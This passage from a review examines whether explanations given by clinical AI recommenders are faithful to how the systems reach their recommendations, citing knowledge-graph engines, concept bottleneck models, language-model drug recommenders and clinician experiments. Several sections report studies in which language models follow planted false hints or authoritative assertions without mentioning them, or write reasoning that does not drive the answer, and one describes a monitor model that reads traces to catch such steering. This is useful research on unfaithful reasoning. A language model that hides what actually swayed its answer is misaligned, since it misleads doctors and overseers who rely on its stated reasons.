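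The replay also showed that the engine's recommendation can depend on how it represents missing data. In ten dengue traces, the record contained only part of the information on hemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that can warn of severe dengue. The engine treated this as partial evidence and recommended urgent review. When the researchers relabelled it as missing, the engine recommended rest and oral fluids instead, although the disease scores and the list of actions were unchanged.

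Das and colleagues call the traces "partial execution records". Some steps list at most eight findings, and the step for supporting evidence leaves out the numerical condition it tested. The traces are therefore not quite enough to reproduce the calculation, though a doctor may prefer the shorter version.

The researchers also checked 33,867 traces from 11,289 patients, mostly for consistent numbers, valid sources and filled-in fields. In a separate experiment, they planted 450 faults, such as a nonexistent source file or a test missing from the approved list. Their checking program caught all 450 and accepted the 90 unaltered traces.

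None of the planted faults was a false medical statement in the knowledge base. If an editor had entered a low platelet count as decisive evidence of influenza, the engine could cite a real finding, a real rule and a real file, and the trace would pass every check. It would describe the calculation faithfully but give the doctor a wrong reason. The paper treats faithfulness and medical correctness as separate questions, and its two clinical authors reviewed the policy for recommendations but not the rest of the medical knowledge.

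Knowledge bases contain errors of this kind. One practical advantage of computing through the knowledge base is that a doctor who spots the false statement has found a cause of the bad score, and correcting the statement changes both the score and the explanation. In a system that looks up reasons after making a recommendation, the same correction would improve the explanation but leave the bad recommendation in place.

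### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept bottleneck model combines a learned network with a readable middle step. One part predicts named concepts from the patient's record x, and another predicts the outcome from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For lisinopril, the concepts might be "nephropathy" and "high blood pressure". The network that finds them in the patient's record stays opaque, but the step from concepts to recommendation can be a short weighted sum. An explanation based on these concepts looks faithful by construction, because the record can affect the recommendation only through them.

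But a predicted concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the number can carry more than its name. Suppose the second part scores lisinopril by

log-odds = 200·(ĉ − 0.905)

where ĉ is the predicted probability of nephropathy. The first part might learn to output 0.91 for patients with nephropathy who have seen a cardiologist and 0.90 for those who haven't. A doctor would read both as "probably nephropathy". Lisinopril's probability would be 0.73 in one case and 0.27 in the other, and the cardiology visit would appear nowhere in the explanation.

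Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The predicted concept Ĉ reveals more about the outcome Y than the true concept C does. In another form, a predicted concept reveals too much about a different concept.

The risk depends on how developers train the two parts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that they can train both parts jointly, train them in sequence, or train the second part on the true concepts. The last option prevents the second part from learning a hidden code. Rounding the concepts to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.90, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage remains. For example,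 the first part could output "no" for a few patients with nephropathy because that improves the final prediction.

Low leakage does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on images. One of them, ECBM, had a leakage score of 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, because it predicts the label from the image rather than the concepts.

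A more direct test is to correct a concept and see whether the prediction improves. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure. They used data from 1,953 intensive-care patients, with concepts such as organ-failure scores and existing lung disease. For a second version, a language model read the patients' notes and added concepts including pneumonia, heart failure and fluid in both lungs.

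They applied the corrections to patients the model had misclassified. In the version without notes, filling in the true values of selected concepts fixed 40 of 46 false positives. Filling in each concept's average over the training patients also fixed 40. Because these patients all started with the wrong diagnosis, any edit that flipped the answer counted as a success, so the 40 corrections are weak evidence that the model used the concepts properly. The version with notes gives stronger evidence, because true values fixed 45 of 55 false positives and averages fixed only 10.

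Adding the notes improved the results by 10–20%, but one of the added concepts was the language model's own impression of whether the patient had ARDS, which is the diagnosis itself rather than a reason for it. In one case this impression was wrong and caused a false positive. The researchers fixed the error by editing the concept, which in effect gave the model the diagnosis.

Narain and colleagues argue that notes reduce leakage because their authors wrote them independently of the study's labels. However, a clinician assigned those labels by reading notes, X-ray reports and heart scans, the same kinds of document that supplied the new concepts. They also cite a near tripling of the mutual information between true and predicted diagnoses, but that figure rises whenever a model becomes more accurate, whether or not anything leaks.

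### What transparency costs

Many developers expect a readable model to be less accurate. The clearest evidence for this trade-off comes from models that Espinosa Zarlenga trained to identify bird species in photographs with only 22 named concepts. A version designed to prevent leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while one that also used 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts almost never covers everything that matters, and proposes training the model on cases with the true concepts filled in, so that it still responds when an expert corrects one. In the leaky model trained this way, the five inputs with the largest weights for each species included, on average, 4.3 of the leak-free model's top five, so the named concepts evidently mattered in both. But the leaky model gained 26 percentage points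 from information that its concepts don't name, and a doctor using a similar model would get no explanation of that part. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but still considers them useful. That seems reasonable if they are labeled as partial on the screen.

The medical results look better for transparency, but they are not decisive. Raghu and colleagues' network predicted death with an AUC of 0.74, against 0.75 for the same network without the extra estimates it produced as supporting evidence. Producing these estimates barely reduced accuracy, but the network could make its predictions without using them. Narain and colleagues' basic bottleneck had to predict from its concepts, and it performed about as well as models without them. However, its concepts were mostly organ-failure scores, which doctors calculate from many of the same measurements that the network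 received, so little information was lost. The researchers also trained both parts jointly, so leakage may have helped.

CKG Reasoner came within about 0.04 of logistic regression's accuracy in five cohorts and fell 0.10 behind in the sixth. If a fair test confirmed the 0.10 gap, it would measure the accuracy lost by using fixed medical knowledge instead of fitting the weights to local patients. It would not measure accuracy lost to transparency, because logistic regression is also transparent. Its terms show exactly how each finding changed the prediction, although they come from patients' outcomes and give no medical reason.

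The loss in accuracy therefore seems to depend on how much of the information that predicts the outcome can be expressed in the concepts or axioms. A hospital can measure this loss by training an unconstrained model on the same patients and testing both models on the same new patients. None of these clinical studies made that comparison for a recommender that computes entirely through a knowledge base.

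## Language models that write reasons from a knowledge base

A language model can read a patient's record alongside statements from a knowledge base, then write a recommendation and the reasons for it in ordinary prose. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. The order of the two parts therefore matters. Write x for the record, K for the knowledge base, r for the reasons and y for the recommendation, with ~ meaning "drawn from":

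reasons last: y = f(x), then r ~ P(r | x, y, K)

reasons first: r ~ P(r | x, K), then y ~ P(y | x, r, K)

Reasons can affect a recommendation only if they come before it. Even then, the model also has the record as input when it writes the recommendation. It could write that ACE inhibitors protect diabetic kidneys, then recommend lisinopril because the record shows the man had it at his last visit.

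### KPI: the diagnosis comes first

*Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents KPI, which predicts a disease from patients' descriptions of their symptoms and details such as age and sex. The data are about 30,700 consultation records from the public dataset Haodf, in six groups: colds, pneumonia, diabetes, depression, coronary heart disease and lung cancer.

A language model, GLM-4 Flash, first reads descriptions of diseases and turns them into a knowledge graph. A graph network then computes a vector dⱼ for each disease, and a text network computes a vector h for the patient. KPI predicts the disease whose vector points in the most similar direction:

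ŷ = the disease j with the highest cos(h, dⱼ)

The program collects the part of the graph within two links of the predicted disease only after making the prediction. It sends these triples to GLM-4 Flash with the patient's description and the predicted disease, and asks for an explanation in under 50 words. Each triple has a score, and the prompt includes an instruction to treat high scores as stronger evidence. But the scores measure how well concepts match a query based partly on the patient's keywords, not how much those concepts affected the prediction.

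During training, KPI does use such a subgraph. It computes a second patient vector from the graph around the correct disease and pulls h towards that vector. It can't do this for a new patient, because the correct disease isn't yet known. The triples in the explanation are therefore not used directly in the prediction, unlike the links that a path-finder follows to reach a disease.

The graph as a whole influences KPI through the disease vectors. When Zhao and colleagues started training from random disease vectors instead, KPI ranked the right diagnosis first in 80% of lung cancer cases, down from 89%, and in 63% of diabetes cases, down from 76%. The random vectors did slightly better for depression and heart disease. Overall, KPI was much more accurate than PoMP, an earlier system for the same task. It ranked the right diagnosis first for 88% of colds, compared with 10% for PoMP, and for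 68% of heart disease cases, compared with 55%.

One patient reported a stuffy nose, a cough, a sore throat, phlegm and a recent fever. KPI predicted pneumonia, and its explanation cited the fever, cough, sore throat and phlegm. Google's Gemini predicted a cold, citing the stuffy nose, cough, sore throat and fever. Each explanation fits its diagnosis, although both cite nearly the same symptoms. If KPI had predicted a cold, it would have searched the graph around "cold" and asked GLM-4 Flash to justify that diagnosis.

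Four physicians rated 60 of KPI's explanations from 0 to 5. The averages were 4.3 for medical soundness, 4.1 for fit with the patient's description and 4.2 for clarity. The explanations therefore scored well on plausibility, but none of the three criteria concerns how KPI made its prediction. Repeating the ratings with planted diagnoses, like the planted recommendations described earlier, would show whether physicians rate explanations just as highly when KPI never made the diagnosis.

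### RES-MR: the reasons come first

RES-MR, the drug recommender from the first section, writes its reasons before its list of drugs. To prepare training examples, a program searches PrimeKG for concepts one link away from the patient's diagnoses and procedures, and for five more that resemble the doctor's note. GPT-5 receives the current visit, the retrieved facts and the drugs the doctor prescribed, and writes step-by-step reasons for that prescription. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters then learns to write GPT-5's reasons followed by the drugs, without seeing the drugs in advance.

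GPT-5 therefore had to justify whatever the doctor had prescribed. If a doctor renewed lisinopril out of habit, GPT-5 would still have looked for a medical reason. *RES-MR* doesn't list earlier visits among GPT-5's inputs, while the smaller model receives up to three, including their prescriptions. It could learn to repeat an old prescription, but the training examples would give it little practice in writing "because he had it last time". (The notes do mention drugs that patients were taking on admission, so GPT-5 had some of this information.)

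In a second stage of training, the smaller model writes four complete answers for each case, and the training procedure strengthens those with higher rewards:

R = (1 − ρ)Rₑ − ρRₛ

Rₑ rises with the overlap between the recommended and prescribed drugs, and with the similarity of the recommended drugs to those that the graph links to the patient's conditions. Rₛ rises with dangerous drug combinations and with similarity to contraindicated drugs. The weight ρ shifts the balance towards safety. Every term depends on the drugs, except for a fixed penalty for a badly formatted answer. Training can favour reasons that lead to a better list of drugs, but reasons that had no effect on the list would earn the same reward as reasons that produced it.

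RES-MR's developers took 12,433 visits from MIMIC-III and set aside a sixth of the patients for testing. The system's recommendations for those patients' last visits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.280 with the doctors' prescriptions, compared with 0.260 for the best of 13 other systems. On the larger MIMIC-IV, the figures were 0.253 and 0.240. The developers kept all 593 drugs in MIMIC-III, which makes the task harder than in many earlier studies.

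They also trained reduced versions on MIMIC-III:

| Version | Overlap with prescriptions | Drug pairs that interact |
|---|---|---|
| Full RES-MR | 0.280 | 10.3% |
| Trained without reasons | 0.241 | 14.7% |
| No facts from the knowledge graph | 0.224 | 16.3% |
| No second stage of training | 0.267 | 15.1% |

This is good evidence that the reasons and the retrieved facts help on average. *RES-MR* credits the improvement to clinical reasoning rather than to learning which drugs and diagnoses occur together, but the comparison can't separate the two. The smaller model may have learned useful associations between drugs and diseases from GPT-5's text. Those associations would remain in its weights even if the reasons it writes for a new patient had no effect on which drugs it recommends.

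The tests of the explanations have similar limits. The explanations scored 0.454 on BLEURT, which measures similarity in meaning to reference explanations. In another test, GPT-5 and three people with medical or pharmaceutical training compared explanations for 50 cases and preferred RES-MR's to those of the other systems. GPT-5 was not an independent judge, since it had written the examples that RES-MR learned to imitate. Nobody tested whether changing the reasons would change the recommended drugs.

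In one explanation, the system attributes a patient's potassium loss to "aggressive diuresis". It recommends furosemide, which causes such losses, together with potassium chloride, and the pharmacology is sound. A tester could check whether the sentence about potassium loss led the model to recommend potassium chloride by replacing it with one about high potassium and letting the model continue from there.

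### Three meanings of agreement

A claim that an explanation is "grounded" or "faithful" can refer to any of three comparisons.

| What the explanation should agree with | How to check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge base | Look up each medical statement | The statements may have had no effect on the answer |
| The retrieved text | Compare each claim with the passages in the prompt | The passages may be false, incomplete or unnecessary |
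| The model's own computation | Change a fact, passage or reason and rerun the model | The answer may be bad medicine |

An explanation that agrees with the retrieved text can still contradict the knowledge base, because the program retrieves only part of it. Suppose a program retrieves "lisinopril may treat high blood pressure" for a pregnant woman but misses the entry listing pregnancy as a contraindication. The explanation "The evidence supports lisinopril" would then match the prompt but not the full knowledge base.

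Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the retrieved text. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, show how medically unsound an answer can be while still agreeing with that text. They took 203 questions that compare treatments, each paired with the clinical trials needed to answer it. In both the questions and the trials, they replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unsuitable medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance, which gave 809 altered cases.

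Given the altered trials, nine language models mostly answered as though the treatment were real. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by 13 percentage points or more. One answer interpreted "SIM card" as something that might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. The models answered "uncertain" more often without the trials, so the trials evidently affected their answers. An explanation that cited the trials could therefore correctly identify what drove an answer even if that answer recommended a poison.

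*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that real but outdated medical evidence can lead a model to wrongly answer a question it gets right without retrieval. An explanation based on that evidence would match its source even though the answer is wrong. According to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a generated answer may also not reflect the retrieved sources, even when its citations look relevant.

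A correct citation may also be unnecessary. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six general-purpose models on 125 questions about Wikidata, a general knowledge graph. The score is an F1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. In these conditions, the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge as well:

| Facts in the prompt | F1 |
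|---|---|
| The right part of the graph | 0.627 |
| None | 0.299 |
| An unrelated part of the graph | 0.231 |

The facts clearly mattered on average, but the models could answer some questions without them. On those questions, a model might cite a supplied fact but give the same answer it would have given without it. In a separate test, Canedo kept the triples that lead to the answer and replaced up to about half of the prompt's triples with irrelevant ones, which changed F1 by only 0.003. An explanation that cited one of the other triples would therefore usually cite something the answer didn't need.

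A medical version of this test could remove "lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor" from the prompt. The recommendation might well stay the same, because most language models learned that fact in training. The fact could still have contributed to the recommendation, but the copy from the knowledge base would not have been necessary.

### Facts and hints that the reasons leave out

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. About 10% of these deletions changed the answer, compared with 23.3% in Bolla and colleagues' study of other models. As in that study, the remaining clues may often have been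 enough to reach the same answer.

Deletions lowered average accuracy for all three models, by one to five percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this is misleading because they calculated the first rate on questions the model had answered wrong and the second on questions it had answered right. GPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers that a deletion could correct, and 92 right ones that it could spoil.

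The researchers then added a false hint, such as "The correct answer is option B." Claude chose the hinted answer 80% of the time, GPT-5 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, while explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. This is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the deletions, because the hint clearly changed many answers, and the explanations that didn't mention it gave medical reasons instead.

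*MedOmni-45°* (2025), a benchmark of misleading medical prompts, counts reasoning as faithful if it mentions the misleading cue when the answer changes. This is a useful minimum standard, but a model could mention the cue, dismiss it and follow it anyway, and the reasoning would still misdescribe the cue's influence.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compares bare assertions of a wrong answer with fabricated medical evidence for the same answer. The study used 8,627 questions to measure how often models chose the wrong answer, and 1,153 to measure how often their responses didn't mention the assertion or evidence.

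| Model | Chose the planted answer after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

An assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the planted answer by 71 percentage points when the prompt attributed it to an authority, but by only 4 when the prompt attributed it to the patient. A hospital record can contain similar assertions, such as an old misdiagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note.

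Omitting a cue isn't always unfaithful. GPT-5.4 chose the planted answer in only 2% of the responses that left out the false evidence, so the evidence usually hadn't swayed its answer. But it chose the planted answer in 61% of the responses that left out the assertion. Because 87% of its responses to an assertion left it out (see the table), roughly half of all those responses followed the assertion without mentioning it.

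The two open models also produce a reasoning trace, a longer working text that precedes the response. These traces left out the cue in at most 19% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that read the traces and responses to look for outside influence, caught 78% of the steered answers using gpt-oss-120b's trace, but at most 32% using any model's response. In each case it wrongly flagged 5% of the unsteered answers. The researchers wrote its instructions after studying the same data, so these rates may overstate its accuracy. Companies withhold the full traces of their most capable models, so doctors who use those models usually see only the response, which is less informative.

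### Changing the reasons themselves

A tester can also leave the hints out and ask whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran about 364,000 trials on 14 language models and four sets of medical questions. In one experiment, they reversed a symptom, changed "mild" to "severe", or altered the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The averages for the 11 open models work out as follows:

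| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, which they call decoupling. Some of these cases are clear failures. For example, when the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B kept discussing the acute form. But two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edits and judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of them. A doctor wouldn't necessarily mention a new age that made no difference to the treatment.

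The 16.6% looks worse for faithfulness, because the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the edit. Some of these changes must come from unstable answers, though, because the models changed their answers about as often after harmless edits, such as an added irrelevant sentence.

In another experiment, the researchers damaged the reasoning but left the question unchanged. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted a step, changed a key word, swapped two steps or inserted filler, and then had the model continue to an answer. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models evidently didn't need intact reasoning to do about as well. They may still have used the reasoning before it was damaged, since they could reread the question and solve it again.

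Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did. Some results don't fit even the "decorative" label. Asking for reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, and *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports a drop of 5.7 points for a medical model that scored 47.6% without reasoning. Reasoning with no influence shouldn't make answers worse, although the different prompt may explain part of the drop. In one of that paper's examples, the model correctly answered "candidiasis" when asked directly, but chose tuberculosis when asked to reason, even after noting that tuberculosis is rare in children.

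Linzmayer and Elhadad provide more direct evidence that reasoning can affect an answer. They selected 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at several points and had the model complete each partial trace 30 times, given the same question without the cue. When the cue had been false evidence, the probability of the planted answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace. When it had been a bare assertion, this took almost three-quarters of the trace.

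Since the new prompt didn't contain the cue, the partial trace must have carried the cue's influence. The reasoning therefore affected the answer, but it didn't show where that influence came from. However, the researchers chose traces in which the cue had a large effect, so the result may not apply to ordinary cases. They also didn't compare these traces with traces from questions without the cue, and models may simply settle on an answer late.

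A model can also favour an answer before it writes any reasons. Mo and colleagues measured the probabilities that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct assigned to each possible answer before it produced any tokens. Once the prompt included the trials, most of the probability was already on one answer, even for absurd treatments. If the model writes its reasons first, it may still change that answer, but the reasons may only elaborate on it.

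*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models may follow an explicit answer in the reasoning instead of the argument around it. The reasons given by RES-MR, a drug recommender, often name the drug, as in "Restart Warfarin post-op". If a tester changed "warfarin" to "heparin" there and the recommendation changed too, the model might only have copied the name. The tester should instead change the medical argument and leave out drug names.

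In October 2026, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* described the lack of such tests for free text and for records that follow patients over time. A test of RES-MR could start with

effect of the reasons = P(y | x, r, K) − P(y | x, r′, K)

where r′ is a different medical argument and everything else stays the same. Suppose the probability of lisinopril for the man with nephropathy stays at 0.85 when the reasons describe a broken wrist instead of his kidneys. Suppose it falls to 0.30 when the tester restores the original reasons and deletes lisinopril from his last visit. The model would then have relied mainly on his old prescription, even though it wrote about his kidneys first.

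## What clinicians and regulators need from an explanation

Suppose a tester finds that the model relied mainly on the man's old prescription. His doctor might still prescribe lisinopril, because ACE inhibitors slow diabetic kidney disease. If the medical reason on her screen is sound, it isn't obvious that she loses anything when the model relied on something else.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

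*Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (Rudin, 2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and a hospital wouldn't need the model. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic and colleagues, 2021) calls such explanations "fool's gold" because they rationalise an output and give only a false sense of understanding. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi and colleagues, 2021) adds that knowing how a model reached an output doesn't show that the output is right.

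Rudin's argument rules out complete faithfulness, but a doctor seldom needs it. In the earlier example, "Mostly because he saw a cardiologist" leaves out part of what model 1 computed but gives the doctor the most important fact about the recommendation. The charge of rationalising is more serious for an explanation that a program builds from an ontology alone, because surrogates and attribution methods at least use the model's outputs. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is less serious for such an explanation, because it gives medical reasons, which an account of the model alone lacks.

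*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reviews the evidence against such explanations before defending them. One study found that explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models. In another, explanations with no content produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. Other experiments found that explanations sometimes worsened people's performance with the AI or increased automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for other information.

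Hatherley and colleagues reply that post-hoc explanations can still help doctors understand what a model does, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. They define these explanations as attempts to reverse-engineer a model from its inputs and outputs. Doctor XAI meets this definition because it fits a decision tree to a model's outputs. Their defence may not apply to a program that only searches an ontology for links between a diagnosis and a drug, because such a program does not try to reverse-engineer the model.

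### Explanations made without the model

Hatherley and colleagues use "understanding" to mean a practical ability to predict how the output would change with the patient's data, which lets a doctor judge how much weight to give the output. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved such predictions. They also point out that idealisations in science can be useful even though they are false. But an idealisation is useful because it resembles its object in some respects, and a chain of axioms written without reference to the model resembles the model only by chance. A doctor who reads "because of his nephropathy" will expect a weaker recommendation for a patient without nephropathy, and she will often be wrong if the model relies on cardiology visits instead.

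The argument about accuracy applies better to knowledge-based explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced its prediction, because they were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. A purely medical reason could help a doctor similarly without describing the model.

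For example, suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and a program finds a medical reason for 72 of those 80 and for 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Recommendations with a reason are then right 84% of the time (72 of 86), and those without one 57% of the time (8 of 14). Since 80% of all recommendations are right, the doctor learns much more from a missing reason than from seeing one. Developers who hide recommendations without a reason should therefore at least tell her that they do. She could also lose the benefit if she mistakes the reason for the model's own and trusts the recommendation more than 84% accuracy warrants.

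Hatherley and colleagues note that a reason can justify a decision without being the real reason for it. In their example, a manager cites lack of money when rejecting a technical upgrade but is really worried about his own role. Lack of money is still a good reason to reject the upgrade. But finding the money wouldn't change his decision, a difficulty they connect with Babic and colleagues' paper.

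Lisinopril raises the same difficulty. If a specialist ruled out nephropathy, the doctor would expect the model to stop recommending the drug. A model that relied on the old prescription would probably keep recommending it, and the program would search the knowledge base again and might give high blood pressure as the new reason. Nephropathy was a sound reason to prescribe lisinopril, but it didn't help the doctor predict when the model would stop recommending it.

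Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining explanations with information about who built the system, how they tested it and where it tends to fail. This is sensible for knowledge-based explanations too. Clinicians could then base their trust in the model on its test results and use the axioms to support the choice of drug.

They also ask why software should meet a higher standard than human experts, whose explanations are often biased and overconfident. One answer is that a colleague can respond to follow-up questions. If the doctor asks her, "Would you still give it if he had never seen a cardiologist?", her answer may be mistaken, but it will be about her own judgement. A program that has only the ontology can't answer that question about the model, even wrongly.

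Explanations that give medical reasons are least useful for detecting bias. If a recommender scored Black and white patients differently, as the language models in Ahsan and Wallace's study did, the program would print the same chain of axioms for both groups.

### Whether accuracy is enough

A more radical view is that doctors can often do without explanations. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) argue that accuracy is usually enough to justify treating the current patient. Citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why it worked. Pierce and colleagues think the best reason to want a causal explanation is that it can improve care for future patients.

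A knowledge-based explanation does little to help discover new causes of disease, since its causal axioms are already in the knowledge base. If a model had found a real but unknown cause of kidney disease, a program restricted to known axioms would leave it out or replace it with a familiar one. An attribution method might draw attention to the new cause, but it might equally draw attention to an accident of the data, as the skull fracture in Chari and colleagues' system probably was.

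Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a recommendation is right for an unusual patient. A recommender could be right about lisinopril for 95% of people with nephropathy but wrongly suggest it for a man whose throat once swelled on ramipril. A separate contraindication check could protect him, which supports Pierce and colleagues' view that safe care doesn't always require explaining the model.

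Pierce and colleagues insist on "semantic transparency", meaning clear and fixed definitions of the terms a system uses. They cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. The models used 44 definitions of the condition. Most were described as following one international standard, but many omitted its criterion for urine output, the standard's best predictor of how patients will fare. Even "patient weight", which that criterion requires, could mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight.

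An ontology can hide differences between the conditions a model predicts. If a program maps all 44 of the model's outputs to a single concept called "acute kidney injury", doctors will read the same explanation for different conditions. Stating the definition used in training would help them more than adding another causal axiom.

### Experiments with clinicians

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing knowledge-based and model-based reasons. It recruited 220 US clinicians online, 195 of whom worked in psychiatry. Each chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios built from five invented patients. Five scenarios had no recommendation. The other 12 had one that supposedly came from a machine-learning model, and a third of those recommendations were wrong.

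Five experts rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs she chose. The clinicians scored 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them, although anyone who always followed the recommendation would have scored 0.667.

The researchers gave some recommendations no explanation and others a placebo stating only that the system used the patient's ICD-9 codes. A feature-based explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. A heuristic-based explanation gave prescribing rules from two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

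| Explanation | Accuracy after a correct recommendation | Accuracy after a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Only the accuracy of 0.262 differed significantly from the 0.357 that clinicians scored without a recommendation. Wrong recommendations with no explanation lowered accuracy by 0.059, so the explanation doesn't account for the whole drop of 0.095. It may account for the other 0.036, but Jacobs and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the explanation types.

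The prescribing rules look safer than the patient facts after a wrong recommendation (0.327 against 0.262). The rules included contraindications, which may have helped clinicians notice a bad choice. However, chance could explain the difference, which is about 1.8 standard errors. That estimate is based on the published confidence intervals and ignores that the same clinicians saw both types of explanation.

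The result can't show that explanations based on medical knowledge are better than faithful ones, because the experiment had no model for an explanation to be faithful or unfaithful to. The researchers invented the recommendations and the facts that had "contributed" to them. They also labelled each recommendation as the work of a different model, so that clinicians couldn't form a general view of any one model's accuracy. This was a good way to study how people react to errors.

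Doctor XAI's developers tested explanations of a real model in Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*. Their analysis covered 41 healthcare workers, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each read two patients' histories and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future. They then saw the model's prediction, with an explanation for one patient and without one for the other, and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far they moved:

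weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

With an explanation, participants moved a median of 0.33 of the way from their initial estimate to the model's prediction, compared with 0.12 without one, a significant difference. The model's prediction always counted as 100%, so a nurse who started at 40% would move to about 60% with an explanation and 47% without one. Participants did not report significantly more trust in the system with explanations, or a stronger intention to use it.

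Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom the model was right, so moving towards its prediction was always an improvement. They therefore can't tell whether explanations made people better at judging the advice or just more willing to follow it. They also compared an explanation only with no explanation, so a purely medical reason might have moved people just as far towards the prediction.

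Several participants complained of too much information and confusing ICD-9 codes, and one objected that the display highlighted only the riskier codes in the record. The researchers responded with a new design that starts with a plain sentence and shows the codes on request.

Putting an explanation into plain sentences can introduce new errors. In the paper's example, the decision tree required a score above 0.3125 for a past angioplasty, a procedure to open a blocked artery. The program worded this as an angioplasty diagnosis "at least once in the last two visits". A patient whose only such diagnosis came from the second-to-last visit would fit that wording but score 0.25, too low to meet the tree's condition. A clinician reading the sentence therefore sees an approximation of the tree, which itself approximates the model.

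In *A Mobile App That Addresses Interpretability Challenges in Machine Learning–Based Diabetes Predictions*, Hendawi, Li and Roy (2023) tested XAI4Diabetes, an app that uses attribution methods to estimate which facts raised a patient's predicted risk of diabetes and a knowledge graph to explain what those facts mean. For instance, a doctor who sees "alopecia" in the data can tap it to read a definition and follow a link to a medical source.

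Ten physicians tried the app on four cases and filled in a survey. Nine found the explanations clear and reasonable, and eight said the app increased their trust in AI predictions. Only six agreed that the explanations helped them understand how the model produced its predictions. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the knowledge graph from that of the attribution scores or the app's general design. All ten said the predictions matched their own medical opinions, which could have raised their trust even without the explanations.

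Jacobs and colleagues' results are another reason to be cautious about surveys. Clinicians were least accurate when wrong recommendations were explained with patient facts, yet they rated these recommendations at least as helpful as wrong ones with other explanations.

Hendawi and colleagues also report numerical tests of faithfulness for the attribution scores, but not for the knowledge graph. One test compared the important features across models trained from different random starting points and found overlaps of 0.74 to 0.93. These overlaps show consistency, but they are not evidence of faithfulness, because a program that always listed the same features would score 1.

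### What a study of faithfulness would need

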